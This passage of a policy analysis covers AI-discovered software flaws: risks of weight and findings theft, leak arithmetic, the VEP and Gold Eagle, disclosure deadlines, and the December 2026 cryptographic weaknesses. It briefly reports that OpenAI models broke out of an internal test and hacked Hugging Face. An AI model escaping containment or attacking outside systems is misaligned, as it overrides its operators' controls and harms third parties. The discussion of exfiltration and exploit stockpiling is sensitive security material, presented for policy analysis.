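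The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. The public took about seven years to learn that a Chinese group had copied the American exploit behind Jian, and a state with stolen weights would have the same reason to keep quiet. It could run the model on its own computers, where the developer could not monitor it, so the developer's best chance of discovering the theft is while somebody is copying the files.

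### Stolen lists of flaws

A thief may steal a restricted model's findings instead of the model itself if the findings are easier to steal. A list of unpatched flaws is immediately useful, even to someone who could not run the model, and it may include working exploits.

More people hold these findings than hold the weights. The developer has them, and so do the partner that ran the search, the outside firms that check the results and the maintainers who have to write the patches. Some of those maintainers are volunteers with no security staff. If someone steals a list of findings by copying it, the owner may not notice, because the original is still there. The CIA took 321 days to notice that Schulte had copied its files.

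Most flaws on a stolen list would probably never lead to an attack. Attackers have exploited only 5 or 6 per cent of discovered flaws in the past, according to Just Security. At that rate, they would exploit between 220 and 270 of the roughly 4,450 reported flaws in Anthropic's backlog that have no known patch. The share could now be higher, because the old rate reflects how much work it used to take to write an exploit. A thief could give the descriptions to a good public model, which would not have to search for the flaws, and try many more of them.

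Findings can also leak in the same way as training data. Anthropic reports that some companies that resell access to AI models save their customers' exchanges and sell them to developers, often without the customers' knowledge. Exchanges that passed through Chinese developers to Claude contained internal code and working passwords. If a security team looked for flaws through a dishonest reseller, the saved exchanges would be both training data for an imitation of the model and a list of weaknesses in the team's own software.

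If the owner of a stolen list of flaws knows about the theft, it can at least limit the damage by telling the affected makers which flaws are now urgent. Each patch then protects the computers it is installed on from one of those flaws. For this reason, a developer should keep a record of who has received each finding. The owner can also reduce the potential loss by giving staff only the findings they are working on, much as the CIA's reviewers recommended for hacking tools.

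### A leaked exploit compared with leaked weights

Patching a vulnerability protects updated systems from a leaked exploit, but anyone with leaked model weights can still use them to produce new attacks. If the developer finds a weakness in its filters, it can fix its own service but not a stolen copy.

Weights are harder to steal, however. A model with a trillion one-byte weights fills one terabyte, which takes about 22 hours to copy over a connection of 100 megabits a second. A strict limit on outgoing traffic can stretch this to weeks or months, giving the developer time to notice, but such a limit is hard to apply to servers that must also answer customers. Size is little protection against insiders, because a terabyte fits on a portable drive like the one Williams carried out of Trenchant.

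The thief must also be able to run the model, whereas someone who downloaded EternalBlue in 2017 needed only an ordinary computer. Just loading this model would take 13 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and running many searches at once would take more. A state or a rich criminal group could buy or rent the chips.

Stolen weights go out of date, too. Mythos Preview's lead over models that anyone can download probably lasted about seven months, whereas the exploits in RAND's records stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years. Copying an older model also becomes less worthwhile as building an equal one takes less computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a pace that would reduce it to an eighth in two years.

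A stolen model can cause damage even after other models catch up, because the thief can use it to build a stock of exploits. A thief who built two a month for seven months would have 14. If outsiders discovered half of the underlying flaws each year, about seven would still be secret a year later, when the model was no longer ahead of others. A thief who expected the model to go out of date would have good reason to use it heavily at the start.

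A developer whose model weights are stolen therefore has to act quickly. It still has the model, so it can give many more defenders access and pay for searches of the most widely used software, to try to find the same flaws before the thief does. Restricting access no longer protects anyone from the thief, though it may still keep the model from other attackers. The developer would have to admit the theft, at least to its partners and the government, and companies may be as reluctant to do so as intelligence agencies have been.

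Unlike stored exploits, models can also break out of containment and attack other systems. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own models broke out of an internal test in July 2026 and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

### How the risk grows with the number of holders

The calculation used above for early-warning partners works for any number of holders. With *n* independent holders, each with a yearly leak chance *p*, the chance of at least one leak is:

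1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table uses an invented rate of 0.5 per cent a year, half the rate assumed for those partners.

| Holders | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| 12, as at Glasswing's launch | 6% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 200 | 63% |

The number of holders, *n*, has to include vendors and contractors as well as the partners on a published list, because the people who used Mythos Preview in April got in through a vendor.

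The holders are also not independent. Many of them use the same cloud companies, security products and contractors, so one break-in can expose several at once. Suppose that half of each holder's risk comes from a single supplier that all 200 share, and the other half is its own. Each holder still has a chance of about 0.5 per cent, but the chance of at least one leak in a year falls from 63 to about 40 per cent. But a break-in at the supplier would expose all 200 together, and the developer would have to cut off every defender to be sure of stopping the thief.

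One leak can also make later leaks more or less likely. An attacker who gets in through one partner can try the same method on others, but if the developer notices, it can tighten its rules for every partner.

The formula applies to access and findings, but not to weights that stay with the developer, because a new partner gets a login rather than a copy of the model. For weights, *n* is the number of places that store them, such as the developer's own data centres and those of the cloud companies that run the model. A government that received the weights for testing would add one more. When Meta sent LLaMA's weights to researchers, each of them became a holder, and a single leak made the weights public.

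With four such places and the same 0.5 per cent, the chance of losing the weights in a year is about 2 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for a leak of access among 200 partners. Leaked access is therefore about 32 times as likely as stolen weights, so the four places are the greater danger only if stolen weights would do more than 32 times as much harm. That seems quite possible, because a developer can close an account once it notices a problem, while a thief with the weights can use the model for as long as it is worth running.

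## Who decides what happens to flaws that AI finds

An unrepaired flaw is less likely to leak when few people know about it, but the product's maker has to know about it to fix it. When a restricted model finds a serious flaw, the rules about telling the maker depend on who ran the model. An AI developer follows a policy it wrote itself, and an American intelligence agency may ask to keep the flaw secret from the maker. Some flaws reach Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse, and the government has published no rule on withholding such flaws.

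### One flaw, four finders

Suppose the flaw is in a network appliance that thousands of organisations use to let their staff connect from home, and that an attacker could take over the appliance without a password.

A software maker that finds a flaw by scanning its own code decides how fast to produce a patch. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) does not cover flaws that the maker already knows about. Some delay may be unavoidable, because a company with many serious flaws to repair has to leave some open while it fixes others. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint, according to a ProPublica report that Techdirt republished. A Microsoft manager told colleagues in May that engineers were in "a mad dash" to catch up.

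A company scanning its own product may find a flaw in an open-source library that many other products use. It can fix its own copy without disclosing the flaw, because the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) binds only the government.

When Anthropic finds a flaw, its policy is to tell the software's maker and wait, currently for 90 days, before publishing it. Anthropic wrote that policy and can change it.

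An intelligence agency that finds a flaw with AI must submit it to the VEP and may recommend keeping it secret. The agency can delay disclosure on its own until it submits the flaw, after which the review board can keep it secret. If the agency used a model that runs on the developer's computers, the developer may also have a record of the finding, so a private company could know about a flaw that the government has decided to keep secret.

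The flaw could also reach Gold Eagle, for example, if a power company found it in an appliance on its own network and reported it.

| Who has the flaw | Who must tell the maker | Who may delay | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker | Nobody | The maker | None under the VEP |
| An AI developer | The developer, under its own policy | The developer | 90 days before publication at Anthropic |
| An intelligence agency | Normally the agency, if the board chooses disclosure | The agency, then the board | Yearly review of retained flaws |
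| Gold Eagle | No public rule | No public rule | No public rule |

### What Gold Eagle does

The White House launched Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026 under the June executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Government and industry send it the flaws they find, and it ranks them and coordinates repairs. Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix a flaw, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). At the launch, the administration had not named an agency to run it daily or explained how it would protect the data.

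The Treasury now leads this effort, according to *When AI Finds a Software Flaw* (Schlangen, 2026), an article for the Orion Policy Institute. Its partners include the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the Office of the National Cyber Director, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. They are supposed to keep organisations from interfering with each other's work when they scan software, find and confirm flaws, and coordinate repairs and the distribution of patches.

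The Treasury is a reassuring choice to lead because it wants banks to be secure and gains little from keeping flaws open. The NSA's role is harder to judge because it has the same conflict of interest here as in testing AI models. A stream of newly found flaws in popular products would be valuable to its own hackers. There is no public evidence that it has held back a submitted flaw.

Schlangen points out that neither the June order nor a fact sheet CISA issued in August settles who may delay telling a product's maker about a flaw. Under the fact sheet, reports of flaws found with AI go to Gold Eagle, while traditional reports still go to VINCE, CISA's older system for coordinating disclosure. In Schlangen's example, an industry partner reports a flaw in a network appliance to Gold Eagle, and an independent researcher reports the same flaw later that day. The government would then have two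 reports of the same flaw, and the channel each came through could affect how quickly the maker hears about it.

The VEP does not clearly fill this gap. Its charter covers flaws that are new to the government and unknown to the maker, which would include many of Gold Eagle's submissions. But the charter allows agreements with partners to exclude a flaw from review, and a company might submit a flaw under such an agreement. Third Way's *To Patch or Not to Patch* adds that the VEP is separate from government organisations' coordinated disclosure policies. An official handling a Gold Eagle report could therefore reasonably be unsure which procedure to follow.

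### Orion's remedy and the practitioners' doubts

Schlangen wants Congress to require Gold Eagle to record where every confirmed, non-public flaw came from. Officials would also have to notify the maker immediately unless an agency objected, and an agency that wanted a delay for operational reasons would have to refer the flaw to the VEP.

The record of origins would let an inspector check whether a flaw that a hospital supplier reported for repair had ended up as a spying tool. Under the presumption of notice, a maker would hear about a flaw even if the agencies did nothing. The referral is the weakest part, because the VEP has its own exemptions and no firm deadline for submissions. Congress would have to specify that those exemptions do not apply to flaws from Gold Eagle, and that the maker is notified if the board has not decided by a set date.

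Companies can partly protect themselves in the meantime by reporting a flaw to the product's maker before they report it to Gold Eagle. The VEP then no longer covers the flaw, and an agency that wanted to keep it secret could not stop the maker from releasing a patch. The government also has reason to want a clear rule, because companies may stop sending reports if they suspect the NSA is collecting them.

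Practitioners mostly doubt that Gold Eagle can get flaws repaired. *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that analysts raised this doubt as soon as the programme was launched. The experts Geller interviewed thought the government had promised too much, but still expected the programme to help organisations decide what to patch first. That would help open-source maintainers, who have received far more reports than they have patched and need to know which flaws are urgent, but it would not give volunteers more time to write patches.

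Gold Eagle also collects many unrepaired flaws in one place. The objections to China's 48-hour reporting rule therefore apply to it, though less strongly because Americans submit flaws voluntarily. Given the thefts from the CIA and the NSA, officials should explain how they limit access to the flaws, which they could do without describing any of them.

### Why case-by-case review fails at thousands of flaws

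In September 2026, Jason Healey and Michael Daniel argued that the United States must move beyond the VEP because of the large number of flaws that AI will find. They recalled that the NSA's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the makers. The government needed a way to separate those flaws from the ones worth keeping secret, and careful debate among departments suited a small number of hard cases.

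Simple arithmetic illustrates their concern about volume. If American agencies found about 5,100 flaws in a year, as many as Anthropic reported to maintainers by early November, the review board would face about 425 at each of its usual monthly meetings. Discussing each flaw for 15 minutes would take 106 hours. Even if specialists settled nine out of ten cases beforehand, the board would need more than ten hours a month. The specialists would receive about 20 new flaws every working day, and since departments have five working days to respond, each department would have about 100 open at any time.

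Retained flaws also need a review every year. If the board kept a tenth of the 5,100 flaws each year and each stayed secret for 6.9 years, the average in RAND's records, it would eventually have about 3,500 to review annually. By comparison, the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, and Mythos Preview found nearly six times as many critical or important flaws in SharePoint in one month.

These figures may exaggerate the problem, because private companies find most of the flaws now being discovered, and flaws they report directly to makers never reach the VEP. The number of flaws that American agencies find with AI is not public. If nobody wants to keep a flaw, the agencies could also disclose it without a review.

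Even a board with few cases would have trouble keeping its decisions up to date. Its judgement about whether a rival will find a flaw depends on what current models can do, and publicly downloadable models trail the best ones by about four to seven months. A flaw that no downloadable model could find in January might be easy to find by August, five months before the next annual review.

### Default disclosure, quotas and expiry

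Under a strict form of default disclosure, the agency reports every flaw to the product's maker by a fixed date unless the board has approved an exception. American policy already favours disclosure, but an agency that is slow to submit a flaw keeps it in the meantime. Under a strict default, a missed deadline would lead to disclosure. Willcockson's *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process* proposes putting a default of coordinated disclosure into law, which would make it harder for a president to reverse. But the default reduces the board's work only if exceptions are rare, and agencies could ask for hundreds.

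A retention quota would directly limit how many flaws agencies keep. If they could hold only 50 in total, then once they reached that limit they would have to disclose an old flaw whenever they wanted to keep another. Agencies know best which of their flaws produce useful intelligence, so they could choose which to keep without a committee having to compare thousands of cases. An inspector could also check fairly easily that they held no more than 50.

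A quota treats all flaws alike, so agencies would naturally keep the ones that give access to the most phones and routers, which are also the ones that endanger the most people. The government could reduce this problem by counting a flaw in a very common product as several toward the quota, but it would then need to estimate how many people use each product, which even the makers find difficult.

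Automatic expiry would end each retention after a set time unless the board renewed it. The earlier formula for rediscovery can be turned round to set that time. If *r* is the yearly chance that somebody else finds a flaw, and the board wants to keep the total chance to 10 per cent, the term *T*, in years, can be no longer than:

*T* = ln 0.9 / ln(1 − *r*)

| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Longest term |
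|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 21 months |
| 15% (within the range Herr and colleagues found) | nearly 8 months |
| 50% (a guess for strong AI search) | 55 days |

Aitel and Tait thought that an agency needs about two years to make full use of a flaw. At RAND's rediscovery rate, an expiry date would allow nearly that long. At a rate of 50 per cent, it would allow less than two months, so an agency that needed two years would have to either accept a high risk of rediscovery or give up most zero-days. Ofonagoro (2026) argues in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* that faster discovery could reduce the stock available to governments whatever rules they adopt.

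An expiry date might lead an agency to use a flaw heavily just before losing it, which would give more targets a chance to capture the exploit. If the board could find out which agencies did this, it could discourage the practice by refusing them renewals.

The three rules would work better together. Suppose agencies disclosed every flaw by default, could hold no more than 50 exceptions at a time, and each exception expired after six months unless the board renewed it. The board would have at most 100 renewals to consider a year, or about eight at each monthly meeting, however many flaws AI found. It could spend its time on the dangerous cases and rerun the best available models on each product before deciding. These rules would not cover flaws bought under non-disclosure agreements unless Congress or the president ended their exemption from review.

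### Deadlines set by private finders

Private finders already give a software maker a deadline and then publish the flaw, which is a kind of automatic expiry. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches widely used software for zero-days, helped make 90 days the usual deadline. It will cut its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026). Anthropic will move to 30 days a year earlier than Project Zero, but only for the most serious flaws.

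Shorter deadlines make more sense as rediscovery becomes more common. If the rediscovery rate is 50 per cent a year, the chance that somebody else finds a flaw is about 16 per cent during a 90-day wait and about 6 per cent during a 30-day wait. At RAND's rate, the chance is below 2 per cent even over 90 days, so a shorter wait reduces the risk only slightly.

The gain also depends on the maker finishing a patch in time. Microsoft can assign more engineers to a flaw, but a volunteer who maintains a library may miss the deadline, and publication would then expose everyone who uses it. In *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, Schneier (2026) points to an article by Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official, who calls for better coordination of disclosure and sustained investment in automated repair. Without that investment, a 30-day rule may mostly increase the number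 of flaws made public before a patch exists.

### The PHP flaws and OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI proposed a more flexible procedure in October 2026, after two months of helping to deal with serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, reports that the security company Calif found one of two flaws using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Another company, Wiz, independently found both. If a government had been keeping secret the flaw that both companies found, at least two others would have known about it before a patch came out.

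OpenAI's plan is for flaws that affect many products at once. It has five stages:

1. The software's maintainers and a few researchers confirm the flaw and build a patch, using AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that need time to prepare get early notice. A hosting company might test a temporary defence, for example, and a security firm might write filters that block the attack.
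3. The group brings in government.
4. Once the patch and the publication plan are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After releasing the patch, the group publishes advice and helps people install it.

The maintainers have the final say over who learns of a flaw early. OpenAI suggests that they consider an organisation's role in protecting others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Each recipient gets only the information its work requires, which could range from a sign of attack to look for in its network records to a working exploit.

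OpenAI's plan gives the government notice of a flaw but no right to delay the patch. In the PHP case, OpenAI and its partners informed the National Cyber Director's office, CISA, a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force, and foreign partners. OpenAI's listed reasons for changing the timetable are attacks that use the flaw, a leak, a public patch that reveals it, and slow repairs that put users at greater risk. They do not include an agency's wish to use the flaw. But the plan is only a proposal, and an agency told of a flaw in the third stage could try to use it before the patch was ready.

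Any recipient of early notice may leak it, which is also a weakness of Microsoft's programme for security firms. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that word of the PHP flaws got out before the emergency patches of 21 October, and that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the patches, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

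The leak did less damage than many people feared, although one case cannot show that early notice is safe. A longer preparation period gives more organisations time to protect themselves, but it also gives people more time to leak the details. OpenAI warned that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability", and has asked maintainers and operators how long the period should be and how widely to share information.

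It also asked whether governments or operators should be able to use a flaw to patch machines they own or manage but can no longer log in to. This defensive use might help with abandoned equipment, but somebody would first have to keep a working exploit and decide who could be trusted with it.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. None of the procedures above fits this discovery well. The companies said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

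Cryptography makes information readable only to someone with the right key, and lets people check who signed a message or a piece of software. Its security depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A weakness in the mathematics affects every product that uses it, so the algorithm has to be replaced in all of them, with no single maker to notify and no single patch.

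The replacements already exist in post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the US standards for it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets those standards, urged organisations to move to them faster. NIST (2026) also reaffirmed its confidence in the standards, but it based this on research that Anthropic had reported. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) thinks NIST was probably referring to a separate set of papers, which Anthropic published on 30 November.

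Those earlier papers concerned the mathematics behind the new standards, and Anthropic handled them more openly. *Feds*, an article on the news site The Record, reports that the company showed the results to outside cryptographers and the government before publishing them for others to examine (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Publishing was safe because the attack in the papers had no practical use against today's systems.

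The government had revealed the existence of the secret findings three days before the companies did. In a joint statement on 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office said that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies said they did not see "an immediate and widespread threat" to it. That wording does not rule out a threat that is immediate but narrow, such as one that only a few states could carry out. The NSA separately called the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Herald, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026).

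OODA Loop, a security news and research site, quotes a US official's summary of the questions the VEP is meant to settle. Most of them have no full public answer in this case.

| VEP question | Public answer by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| How widely do people use the affected technology? | Partial: it is in current use, but officials have not named it |
| How useful is the weakness to the government? | None |
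| How likely is somebody else to discover it? | Partial: two companies separately found weaknesses |
| How much damage could an adversary do with it? | Partial: no immediate and widespread threat, but a significant one |
| Does another government have access to it? | None about rivals; Britain knows of the discovery |
| Can anyone patch it? | Yes, by moving to post-quantum cryptography |

British officials gave a little more detail. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's chief technology officer, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts. When asked who had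 made the discovery and why the details were secret, he said those questions were "for NSA".

An attack on widely used encryption could help the NSA read foreign communications for as long as foreigners keep using the old algorithms. The agency has nevertheless urged the most sensitive American networks to switch to new ones immediately, and it published that advice where foreign governments can read it. It would probably have said nothing if it simply wanted to keep the weakness for spying, but its advice does not rule out using the weakness before everyone has switched.

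Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. Only people with access to classified information can answer that. If the NSA did know, disclosing them earlier might have avoided a rushed and expensive migration. Soghoian also doubts that the VEP covers attacks on the mathematics of cryptography, and thinks people outside the intelligence agencies should take part in such decisions. There is no public sign that the VEP board considered this case.

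There are some strong arguments for secrecy here. A vulnerable website cannot install a patch overnight. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages to read later, and a published method could help them do so. Moving to new algorithms protects only future messages, so keeping the method secret may protect the messages already collected for a while longer.

It is hard to say how long that protection can last. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems off the old algorithms in the first half of 2027. The British timetable gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030, and a June order from President Trump gave agencies until 2035. If other developers' models could find the same weaknesses within a year or two, many systems would still be using the old algorithms. The companies point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing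 such research.

The secrecy is also incomplete. According to Matishak and Martin, the NSA's guidance instructed operators of sensitive systems to remove several algorithms, including some that protect websites, software and cryptocurrencies, but did not say that anyone had broken them. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied the list and inferred that the discovery might be an attack that works on ordinary computers against 256-bit elliptic curves, a common cryptographic method. Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve was broken. According to Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Rival intelligence services can follow the same clues, and probably have more mathematicians to study them than a website owner does.

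Outside cryptographers could help judge the danger, but Soghoian understands that those who know the details have had to promise secrecy. The companies and the government have not said when the details will be published or who will decide that.
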